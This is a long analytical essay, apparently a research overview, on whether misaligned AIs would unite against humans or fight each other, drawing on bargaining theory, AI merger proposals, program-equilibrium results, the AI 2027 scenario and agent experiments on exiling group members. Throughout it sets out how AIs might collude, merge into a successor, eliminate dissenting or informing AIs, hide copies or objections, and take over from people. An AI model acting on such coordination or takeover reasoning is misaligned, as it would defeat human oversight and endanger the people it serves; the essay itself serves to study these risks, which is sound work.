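Only the last AI prefers to fight. The paperclip maker in the second row is about as greedy as an AI can be, but it still does better by sharing because fighting destroys things it could have used. Titotal's premise therefore applies to fewer goals than it first appears to, though it does apply to an AI that wants sole control, which can't be shared.

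A split also has to last. If either AI expects the other to take the rest later, it must again decide whether to attack first. The table therefore shows only that most pairs of AIs would want a deal if they could rely on it.

The same reasoning applies to humans, but doesn't obviously favour them. The theorem prover could leave people nine tenths of the Earth and lose nothing. The paperclip maker would share with a rival because the rival could hurt it, but would have no such reason to share with people who couldn't hurt it.

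### The AI mafia

Titotal suggests that if several AIs did manage to cooperate, they might pool their knowledge, so that all of them improved faster, and kill any AI that refused to join. Titotal calls this an AI mafia and thinks it is probably the worst case for humanity, because a group can correct its members' mistakes and would be harder to stop than a single AI.

Joining could benefit even AIs that expected to fight each other later. Suppose ten AIs together have an 80 percent chance of beating humanity, eliminate every AI outside the group, and then fight each other on equal terms. Each has an 8 percent chance of winning everything, which is better than the 5.9 percent chance the patient AI has alone in the first table. An AI that would rather not join has to weigh that 8 percent against the risk of being destroyed immediately if it refuses.

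An AI mafia would eliminate dissenting AIs before any AI ruled, because an AI that refused to join might report the plot to humans. That risk would be reason enough to kill it, even if the mafia didn't hate its opinions. An AI that sympathised with humans would be in the most danger, unless it joined and passed what it learned to humans.

Titotal doubts that such a group would last. Its members all plan to destroy each other eventually, so each must watch for another to strike early. The two-rule society held together under similar hatred, but its citizens expected it to go on forever, while the members of an AI mafia know that their alliance will end when they have beaten humanity.

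If one AI gets close to winning alone, the others may unite against it. In what titotal calls the crabs-in-a-bucket scenario, an AI that could kill all humans and all other AIs in a single blow becomes everyone's most urgent problem, so the other AIs help humans stop it. Then another AI takes the lead, and the same thing happens to it. In the coalition model, AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5 likewise unite to stop an AI with a power of 10.

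Humans could benefit from a balance of power among misaligned AIs for some time. The AIs would still oppose any human plan that hurt all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid, but would welcome a human attack on one of their competitors. The balance fails once one AI becomes too powerful for the others to defeat together.

### Humans in the coalition

Another reply to Ruthenis rejects the assumption, made in most of these scenarios, that no AI cares about humans at all. The commenter argues that partly aligned AIs would share some concern for humanity and could form a coalition around it. The misaligned AIs might form a second coalition in response, but only a common enemy would unite them. The commenter compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and expects that Germany and Japan would soon have fought each other if they had won.

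As the commenter notes, the winners also fell out, with the West and the Soviet Union in conflict as soon as the war was over. A coalition that protects humans could likewise contain members who want something very different from them. It would be useful while it lasted, but humans would need to ask in advance who would be strongest afterwards.

Partial alignment is also a matter of degree. An AI that gives human welfare a weight of 1 percent might join the counter-coalition if both sides' offers were otherwise equal, but it might switch sides for a slightly larger share of the spoils. The counter-coalition is much more likely to hold if its members care about humans enough to turn down a better offer.

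Another commenter doubted that AIs would get the chance to conspire, because a developer can run an AI as a service that receives one request, answers it and then forgets everything. It might assess a treatment plan for a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, the safety of a building, without knowing who was asking or whether anyone was watching. But an AI agent that spends days on a project needs to keep notes and exchange messages with other agents, and AIs would need much the same things to conspire.

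Matthew Barnett, who favours legal rights for AIs, thinks the ability to coordinate increases gradually and varies from one AI to another. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. On that view, humans don't have to solve the problem of AIs that cooperate flawlessly, because it won't arise while humans are still in charge. Power would also concentrate gradually enough for people to notice and pull back. Barnett adds that groups who coordinate unusually well already live under ordinary law without overthrowing it.

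As a critic suggested, gradual improvement doesn't rule out AIs eventually acting as one, and the danger may grow much faster than their ability to work together. If a plot among ten AIs fails whenever one of them makes a mistake or informs on the others, it succeeds about 11 percent of the time when each AI is 80 percent reliable. At 90 percent reliability it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Barnett would presumably reply that about nine in ten of the early plots would fail, giving humans plenty of warning. The warning helps only if people notice the failures and act on them. Retraining the plotters until they were no longer caught would be worse than doing nothing.

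Barnett's argument also gives humans reassurance only about the period before the handover. An AI society that coordinated modestly well when it took charge could coordinate perfectly ten years later.

### Keeping AIs different on purpose

If rivalry among AIs protects humans, developers could try to encourage it. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use results in mathematical logic to argue that nobody can guarantee full alignment in a sufficiently general AI. They propose managing misalignment, rather than trying to eliminate it, with a population of competing AIs whose goals differ or only partly overlap. The AIs closest to human interests would cooperate to stop any single system from dominating, according to the version published in PNAS Nexus, *Neurodivergent influenceability in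 agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026).

One argument for diversity is that the chance of all the AIs turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided they are independent. If each of five independent AIs has a 10 percent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000.

Independence is hard to achieve. If there is a 2 percent chance of a shared flaw that would make all the AIs harmful, the chance that they all fail together is at least 2 percent, however many AIs developers add. Current models make similar mistakes, which is a reason to worry about shared flaws. More accurate models have been found to make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem could get worse. Adding AIs also makes it more likely that at least one turns harmful. If five independent AIs each have a 10 percent chance of turning harmful, the chance that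 at least one does is 41 percent. Diversity is therefore a good defence only if the harmless AIs can stop a harmful one before it does serious damage.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested the idea with debates on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. A human tried to provoke commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, into extreme positions. In separate debates among open models, which anyone can download and modify, two of the models provoked the others, one aggressively and the other by proposing ideas such as government by AI to protect the environment. The commercial models mostly stayed polite, agreed with each other and favoured protecting people. The open models changed their positions more and produced a wider range of views, with more than 12 clusters of opinion compared with at most 5 among the commercial models.

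King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the open models as the more resilient group because they are less likely to settle on one harmful opinion. The rigidity that made commercial models hard to corrupt would also make them hard to correct if they were already misaligned. But a model that is easy to talk out of a bad position may be just as easy to talk into one, and two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the open models faced two provocateurs and the commercial models faced one.

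The models in the debates also had no power over each other, such as the ability to switch another model off or take its computers. The experiment is therefore evidence about diversity of opinion, but it provides very little evidence about whether diverse AIs would restrain a dangerous one.

Competing AIs may also collude against other players when they get an opportunity. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents a secret tool that worked only if two partners both agreed to use it. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players. The researchers describe a pattern in which agents acknowledge such problems and then go ahead anyway.

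Developers could go further and train AIs to be bad at cooperating, for instance by rewarding them for betraying each other. Kokotajlo thinks this might work but doesn't expect anyone to do it by default. Customers want agents that work well in teams, and an AI that had learned to betray other AIs might betray humans too.

### When each side would be right

| | AIs are more likely to unite against humans if | AIs are more likely to fight, or to side with humans, if |
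|---|---|---|
| Goals | each would be content for another to win | each wants power for itself |
| Sharing | part of the resources is worth having | only total victory counts |
| Deals | they can check and enforce them | any of them can cheat unnoticed |
| Attacking first | brings little advantage | wins most fights |
| Growth | they stay evenly matched | one pulls ahead, or new rivals keep arriving |
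| Humans | threaten all AIs and can help none of them | can tip the balance between AIs |
| Sympathy | no capable AI cares about humans | several care enough to refuse a better offer |

Misaligned AIs may unite while they need each other to defeat humans, then fight once they have won. Both sides of the dispute would then be right, but the fighting would come too late to help the people the AIs had defeated.

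Fighting among AIs doesn't make humans safe either. A war between two AIs that don't care about people could destroy the power plants and farms that people live on. Kokotajlo notes that an AI that doesn't worry about harming bystanders would have an advantage in such a war.

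## Could rival AIs make deals that hold, or merge?

A war that wrecks power plants and data centres also harms the AIs that fight it, so most of them would prefer a deal if they could rely on one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) made the same point about states. He therefore thought a good explanation of a war has to identify what stopped the two sides from finding a peaceful division they both preferred, as well as what each hoped to gain by fighting.

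### The bargaining range

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want the same stock of computers. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the computers. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the stock, so it should accept any share above 0.48. B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it should accept any split that leaves A with less than 0.68. Both therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. The width of this bargaining range, 0.20, equals the share of the computers that war would destroy.

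If A were stronger, it would get better terms, but there would still be a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. With a 95 percent chance of winning, A should accept any share above 0.76, and B should accept any deal that leaves A with less than 0.96. The range closes only as the losses from fighting approach zero. For this reason, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AIs of roughly human power. People don't bargain with ants, because they lose almost nothing by fighting them.

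### Bluffing

A and B may disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance, A wants at least 64% of the computers and B wants at least 48%. No split can satisfy both, because those shares add up to more than 100%.

They can't solve this just by telling each other what they know. Each gets a better share if the other believes it is strong, so neither should trust the other's boasts. The truth can also be dangerous to reveal. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904, when many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing that its forces were strong, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to fight would have made it harder to win.

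Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge each other badly because AI abilities are hard to measure, the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from, and they may analyse the same evidence differently. Two AIs would also have no earlier wars to learn from, and would find it no easier than humans do to work out their chance of victory from benchmark scores. But they would probably analyse the evidence more alike, since today's models already make similar forecasting errors.

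AIs might also be able to share secrets safely. Each could give its plans to a program that both had checked. The program would estimate the chance of victory, report only that number, and delete everything else. Japan and Russia had no such program. This approach would work only if the program could confirm that the forces in the plans were real and that neither side had left any out.

### A rival that will be stronger next year

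Deals can fail even if both sides agree on their chances of winning a war. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for computers that will produce 100 units of value a year for ten years. A war now would destroy a fifth of that value and give the rest to the winner. B has a 40 percent chance of winning, so its expected gain from fighting is 320 units.

If B keeps the peace, A's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent within a year. A will then offer B only what B could get by fighting at that point, which is 72 for the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B everything the computers produced in the first year, B would get only 172 in total, so it does better by attacking now.

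Both would prefer a deal that gave B 35 a year. B would get 350 instead of 320, and A would get 650 instead of 480. The deal fails because nothing would make A keep to it once A was stronger. Members of a ruling group face the same commitment problem. Fearon points out that in such cases the weakening side fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

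Goldstein thinks this problem would be severe between AIs and humans because AIs improve steadily as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. Between two AIs, though, these improvements matter only if one pulls ahead, because if both become ten times more capable, neither has gained on the other.

A small difference in growth rates can produce a large lead. An AI that doubles its ability every six months will, after three years, be about 1.8 times as capable as a rival that started level and doubles every seven. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, because rational rivals may be able to keep renegotiating if the change is gradual. Rivals might also copy each other's breakthroughs, which would limit any lead. Uneven growth is therefore a real problem between AIs, but probably a smaller one than between AIs and humans,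 whose abilities hardly grow.

A rising power can also make itself less threatening. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. A could do the same by giving B half of every new batch of chips.

Some concessions strengthen the rival who receives them, which lets it demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage this way. AIs would often face the same problem, because they would be dividing the computers they fight with. If one AI gave a rival a tenth of its computers to keep the peace, the rival could use them to demand another tenth. Fearon found that this problem leads to war only when even the smallest possible transfer shifts the balance a lot. Two AIs could keep adjusting the split, because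 computing power can be transferred in small amounts. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to find it very hard to compromise over an off switch, which can't be divided that way.

An advantage from attacking first can also leave no split that both sides prefer to war. Suppose attacking first raised either side's chance of winning by 0.15. To stay at peace, A would want at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 of the computers and B at least 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which adds up to 1.04, more than all of them. Fearon doubted that states often face a first-strike advantage large enough to cause a war by itself. AIs might face one if a cyberattack could disable a rival within seconds.

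### Stakes that can't be split

Some AIs might want things they can't share, like a world that contains nothing but paperclips. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war but doubts that they often do, because the two sides can usually trade something else or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts without fighting.

A lottery that gave A a 60 percent chance of everything would be better for both AIs than a war with the same odds, because it would destroy nothing. But if A lost the draw, it could fight anyway, which would raise its overall chance of winning everything to 84 percent and cut B's from 40 percent to 16 percent. B would then have no reason to enter the lottery. So even when the stakes can't be divided, the real obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to accept the result.

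### Merging

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, describes how two AIs could make a deal without relying on promises. They would build a successor together and hand it everything they control. Neither could break the deal later, because neither would still exist as a separate agent.

In the simplest version, each AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good the AI considers it. The successor then maximises a weighted sum of the two:

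U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two AIs' utilities, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add to 1. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and has weight 0.6, and the other wants pencils and has weight 0.4. Each AI's utility is 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its worst.

| Plan | Paperclip AI's utility | Pencil AI's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Make only pencils | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
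| Make both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 |

The successor makes both paperclips and pencils. The utilities in the last row add up to more than 1 because each AI in this example values its first million paperclips or pencils more than its last million.

The case for using a sum rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017) explain in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the parties have the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. So a successor that didn't maximise such a sum would pass up a plan that was better for at least one party and no worse for the other.

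The reason is geometric. Each plan is a point on a graph, with one AI's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The successor can also choose between plans at random, which fills in the straight lines between the points, so the possible results form a shape without dents. At any point on the upper right edge of such a shape, some straight line touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

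The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the AIs have to bargain over them, and one that would do well in a war can insist on a larger weight.

A weighted sum can also leave the weaker party with much less than its weight suggests. Suppose each AI's utility is proportional to its share of the resources. Moving 1 percent of the resources from pencils to paperclips then always adds 0.006 to the total and subtracts 0.004, so the successor makes only paperclips and the pencil AI gets nothing, despite its weight of 0.4. The pencil AI should therefore insist that the successor either be bound to a fixed split or draw lots to choose its goal. Unlike the earlier lottery, this one would be safe for the weaker party, because no separate paperclip AI would be left to fight over the result.

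The handover is risky because an AI that held back some computers or kept a hidden copy of itself could attack the successor later. To reduce this risk, the two AIs could transfer their resources in small steps, or design the successor to give less weight to the goals of any AI it catches cheating.

### When the parties make different predictions

Harsanyi's result requires the parties to have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show what changes when beliefs differ, using the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Nobody has seen the cake, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

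If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. But suppose it instead promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan to an even split, though neither cares what colour the cake is.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the plan, because the colour affects neither person's utility. Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change as the robot learns more. Each time the robot observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to that observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If they had each been only 60 percent sure about the colour, giving her the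 whole cake would score 18, and the robot would split it.

These shifts build up. Suppose A gave each of ten events a probability of 0.6, B gave each 0.5, and all ten happened. If A and B started with equal weights, A would now have about 86 percent of the weight and B about 14 percent. Each party agrees to this rule because it expects to be the better predictor. The party that turns out to be worse may lose nearly all its influence, and it can't back out after a merger.

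In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of this work, Critch (2017) hoped to help rival nations share one powerful AI instead of racing to build two. He argued that they would be more likely to cooperate if they could bargain more easily over the AI's behaviour. The same mathematics applies if the rivals are AIs, so better tools for sharing an AI could also make it easier for AIs to combine against humans.

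### Programs that read each other

AIs might be able to trust each other without merging if each could read the other's code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

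*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose each player can submit one of two programs. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. DefectBot always defects.

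| One player's payoff | The other submits CliqueBot | The other submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| It submits CliqueBot | 2 | 0 |
| It submits DefectBot | 0 | 0 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player that switched to DefectBot would get 0, not the 3 for defecting against a cooperator, because CliqueBot never cooperates with DefectBot. The two players therefore cooperate in a single round without outside enforcement.

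But CliqueBot would also defect against a copy of itself that had one extra space in the code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that simulate each other. These programs treat two opponents alike if the opponents behave alike. A naive version never finishes, because each program simulates the other simulating it.

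Another program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this possible. Roughly, if a program can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, it can prove that cooperation will happen.

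Duclaux and colleagues tested eight such programs in simulations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When the programs had full access to each other's code, every starting population they sampled ended up cooperating. When the programs had only partial information about each other, cooperation generally rose with the amount they had. AIs may therefore not need to understand each other perfectly to cooperate, although knowing more would help.

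Reading code has been harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are much better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time.

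Newer models would probably do better, but 88 percent isn't enough for a deal in which a mistake is fatal. In the last section's example of two AIs deciding whether to attack each other, an AI should hold back only if it was about 91 percent sure its rival wouldn't attack. The strategies were also short programs written by people, which advanced AIs are not.

### Can a neural network reveal what it wants?

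Today's AIs are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted during training. No line of their code specifies a goal, and they may not have a utility function. One critic of the merging argument compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by reading each other's brain scans. Another pointed out that an AI can copy itself to any computer, which would make it harder to punish for breaking a deal than a person with a body.

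Exact copies avoid part of this problem. Two AIs can check that they have the same numbers without understanding them, as CliqueBot does with code. They would also have to compare their instructions and memories, which may differ. These checks favour a faction of copies over a group of different models, and they don't help humans, who have no code to compare.

Dai replied that AIs wouldn't have to write their goals out as formulas. They might only need to find the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those judgments. If only some AIs had goals that were easy to separate in this way, those AIs could merge and might outcompete the rest. Dai also argued more generally that developers can explore far more kinds of mind than evolution has, and that some of those minds are bound to be much better than humans at coordinating.

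If the AIs build a successor together, they also have less need to understand each other. One AI doesn't need to know everything the other wants, or whether it is honest, as long as both can inspect the successor and the other's resources go to it. The AIs could instead give control of the disputed computers to a short written program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify programs like this, which they can't do with a neural network.

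But a successor capable of running the world would probably be a neural network too, and it might betray both AIs if they were no better than today's developers at giving a network the goals they intended. They would probably be better at this, but two cautious AIs might still put off a merger for years, and the balance of power between them could shift while they waited.

Intelligence does not guarantee cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 test in which models that reasoned better were more likely to defect when they played only once. The test also included ways to sustain cooperation, such as repeated play, reputation and binding contracts. Smarter AIs may need such measures even more than less smart ones.

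### Would they deal with humans instead?

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, includes a merger in one of its two endings. An American AI and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, design a joint successor. Their governments think they are negotiating a peace treaty that the successor will enforce, but it instead pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals and later kills nearly everyone.

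In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to humans and stronger than the Chinese one, which is still misaligned. The United States offers the Chinese AI some resources in distant space in return for its cooperation, and it accepts. The same authors therefore thought a misaligned AI might deal with either side, depending on which had something to offer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that the scenario underestimated how well people could defend themselves. In the forum discussion that followed, one participant asked why misaligned AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI faction could report all the others, and humans could openly offer it a reward.

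Another participant doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. AIs that were much smarter than humans and in use everywhere would probably find some way to communicate. Humans were unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources. Humans might also eventually become unable to tell which faction was misaligned, so an informer's accusation would be hard to judge.

The first participant answered that humans have advantages too, because they can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep. An AI planning to lie and break the law has no courts to back its promises, and the other plotters know what it is willing to do. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons. Ruthenis had argued that AIs would negotiate much faster with each other than with humans, but this participant thought AIs would communicate with each other no better than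 with humans.

How much humans would need to offer an AI to inform on the others depends on what it wants. In the last section's example of an AI mafia, each of ten AIs had an 8 percent chance of winning everything. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible should inform only for more than 8 percent of all future resources. But an AI that could get everything it wanted with 1 percent of those resources should prefer a reliable offer of 1 percent to an 8 percent chance of getting them all. Humans might also need to reward only the first AI that came forward.

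The second participant agreed about AIs that are easily satisfied but still put the chance that humans would make the necessary offers below 50 percent, even if these would prevent a takeover. AIs could also arrange to each keep some bargaining power afterwards, so that they didn't have to trust each other's promises. The first participant conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals and that humans might not, but noted that only a few people would need to make an offer. Even so, a few people couldn't easily give an AI legal rights that a later government wouldn't take away. Kokotajlo asked for a five-page scenario showing how such a deal would come about.

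Goldstein suggests another reason for AIs to prefer each other to humans. States often limit their wars by sparing something that both sides have, such as cities or civilians. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs have too little in common for this. Two AIs would both have data centres and power supplies, so each could spare the other's. Such a rule would protect human cities only if the AIs had put something they valued there.

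### What a merger does to dissent

The parties to a merger give weight to an AI's goals because they would rather include it than fight it. An AI that controls its own data centres and could do serious damage will get some of what it wants, even if the others hate its goals. A dissenting AI that runs on someone else's computers and can't resist has nothing to bargain with, so the merging AIs can leave its goals out of the merged AI and delete it.

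Even a small weight on human welfare could benefit humans greatly. Suppose one party to the merger cares only about human welfare and gets a weight of 0.05, and that humans could live extremely well on 1 percent of all resources. Giving them that share adds as much as 0.05 to the successor's total and subtracts less than 0.01, provided the other goals suffer only in proportion to the resources they lose. The successor would therefore look after humans, even though they had no part in the deal.

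The AIs most likely to want a deal or merger may have the least power to insist on one. Bargaining power comes partly from being able to do harm, and an AI that developers have trained never to seize computers or sabotage rivals can't credibly threaten to do either. Dai also points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that refuses, because their successor would have to either allow this or refuse. AIs that stayed under human control might then fall behind those that could merge freely.

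A merger also removes the protection dissenters get from divisions among their rulers, since the merged AI has no weak member that fears being left alone with a stronger one. If all the strongest AIs have merged, dissenters have no rival power to escape to. An AI built after the merger will have had no part in the bargaining, so the merged AI has no reason to give the new AI's goals any weight unless the original parties told it to.

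## What do AI agents do with dissenters in experiments?

A dissenting AI with no bargaining power depends on how other AIs treat it. According to step 5 of the argument, they would comply with its elimination or help carry it out. Researchers can already test a small version of this by giving a few language-model agents a shared problem, some rules and a way to talk, then recording what the agents do.

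A group can end a disagreement by removing the dissenter, for instance by voting it out, or by absorbing it, meaning that the dissenter stays in the group but adopts the majority's position. Either way, nobody is left who objects openly, so a ruler whose subjects absorbed every dissenter would not need to purge any.

### A vote on who must leave

The most detailed experiment on removal is in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which introduces a fishing game called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer has to make up the difference from its savings, or it starves and leaves the game for good. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

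After each catch, the agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A checker tests each program, the agents vote on it, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents or exile a member.

Rehm ran the game with eight models from four companies and three levels of scarcity. In the easiest version, the lake can supply 50 fish a round and the five agents need 35. In the second, the supply is 32.5, so all five can survive only by saving early. In the harshest, the supply is 28, which is enough for four agents but not for five.

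When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the share of communities that finished without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent, though this difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 percent, or one community in 40.

The agents often wrote laws that would have reduced the number of mouths to feed, then voted them down. Across all three versions they made 2,171 proposals:

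| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with a victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that would happen later, with no victim named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the harshest version of the experiment, 118 proposed exile laws named the agents to be exiled, and 91 of those would have removed at least two agents at once, often including the agent that wrote the law. Agents that would have been exiled voted in favour 6 percent of the time, and agents that would have stayed did so only 18 percent of the time.

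Only one of the 91 proposals passed. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed exiling four of its community's five members, including itself, and three of those four voted in favor. Their community was the only one in that version to finish without starvation. A comment in the program described a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The voters had seen only a summary and a list of who would be exiled.

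These agents were responding to a shortage of fish rather than to dissent, so it's hard to tell how well this compares with a purge. They had a stronger reason to remove someone than most rulers would, since the whole group might otherwise starve. But the victims had done nothing to provoke it, and agents might find it easier to exile a member that had defied them.

### Named now or unnamed later

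The last row of the table suggests that exile laws do better when they don't take effect at once. To test this, Rehm took a law from one of the games and showed altered versions of it to all eight models. Only 8.3 percent of votes were in favour when the law would remove a named agent immediately, compared with 54.7 percent when the same removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the ballot listed no victim.

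The voters had noticed the removal. Two thirds of those who voted on the deferred version mentioned it when they explained their vote. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, even more mentioned it. Support fell for both versions, but the deferred one still had 35.4 percent support, compared with 4.2 percent for the other.

The two versions differed both in timing and in whether they named anyone. A follow-up separated these:

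| Share of votes in favour | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal in a later crisis | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing made the bigger difference. Naming the future victim mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. Naming the voter cut support for a deferred removal from 54 to 15 percent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56 to 51 percent.

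A ban on dissent would usually be a deferred law. For example, "Any AI that refuses an order loses its computing power" names nobody and removes nobody on the day it passes. An AI that would never vote to delete a particular colleague might well vote for that rule, and the deletion would then need no second vote. Step 5 might therefore require much less cooperation than it seems to, if the AIs consent before they know who the victim will be. But such laws don't always lead to a removal. Of the 66 deferred exile laws that agents enacted in the games, only 24 were in games where the agents went on to remove anyone.

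### What changed the votes

In another test, Rehm asked for 5,760 votes on a law that would exile one named agent, and sometimes added a short note at the top of the ballot. The second column of this table averages all three levels of scarcity, and the third covers only the harshest level.

| Note on the ballot | Votes to remove another agent | Votes for own removal, harshest scarcity |
|---|---|---|
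| None | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 13.8% |
| Agents have a duty to the community | 56.2% | 91.2% |
| Agents should put their own survival first | 62.9% | 2.5% |

The due-process note said that nobody could be removed without a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions. The note cut support for removing another agent by about 28 percentage points, nearly three times as much as the warning that the victim would die, and support fell in all eight models.

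Agents that expect due process might refuse to join an arbitrary purge of dissenters. But a ruler could meet their conditions by defining disobedience as a violation, documenting it and issuing a warning before the removal. Rehm didn't test a removal that met the conditions, so we don't know how many agents would have voted for it.

Scarcity also made agents much more likely to accept their own removal. Without any note, they accepted it 4 percent of the time when there was plenty of fish and 34 percent of the time when there wasn't enough for everyone. A ruler might therefore gain support for a purge by inventing an emergency. When Rehm searched for a message that would change one model's vote, the search selected a fake official correction that falsely claimed the lake couldn't feed everybody.

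A small pilot by Rehm came closer to the two-rule society. Agents running on four models voted on a law, recorded any ethical concerns privately, and gave a reason that other agents could read. Some were pressured not to criticise the law, and others were threatened or offered a reward for silence. None of this clearly changed how they voted. But when fish were scarce and the models reasoned at length before voting, they more often recorded a concern privately and left moral language out of their public reason. Rehm identified moral language by keyword search, so this is only a hint that agents hide their objections.

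### One agent in charge

Rehm also tried a version in which one agent, the dictator, could enact laws without a vote, and no law could exile it. All the results below come from the harshest level of scarcity, and exiled agents don't count as starved.

| | Communities that finished without starvation | Exile laws that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 3% |
| One dictator | 15.0% | 100% |
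| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 30% |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in the treasury | 27.5% | 10% |

The dictators enacted every exile law that was proposed, but their success rate wasn't much higher than the voters', and the difference could be due to chance. Four of their six successes came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, and the other two from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exile made up about the same share of proposals under a dictator (24 percent) as under majority voting (23 percent). These dictators had absolute power and no reason to fear anyone, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a ruler that could lose its position would act.

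The treasury and extended reasoning were equally effective, with eleven successful communities each. With savings to share out, agents hardly ever proposed exile, and ten of the eleven communities kept all five members. With extended reasoning, all eleven had removed someone. The agents' reluctance to exile each other may therefore not be a lasting protection, because models that reasoned for longer were more willing to do it when it would help the group.

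### Arson, persecution and leaving

Other agents have removed a member for what it did. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. The town hall could permanently delete an agent if 70 percent of voters approved. The laws banned theft, property destruction and deception (Fortune, 2026).

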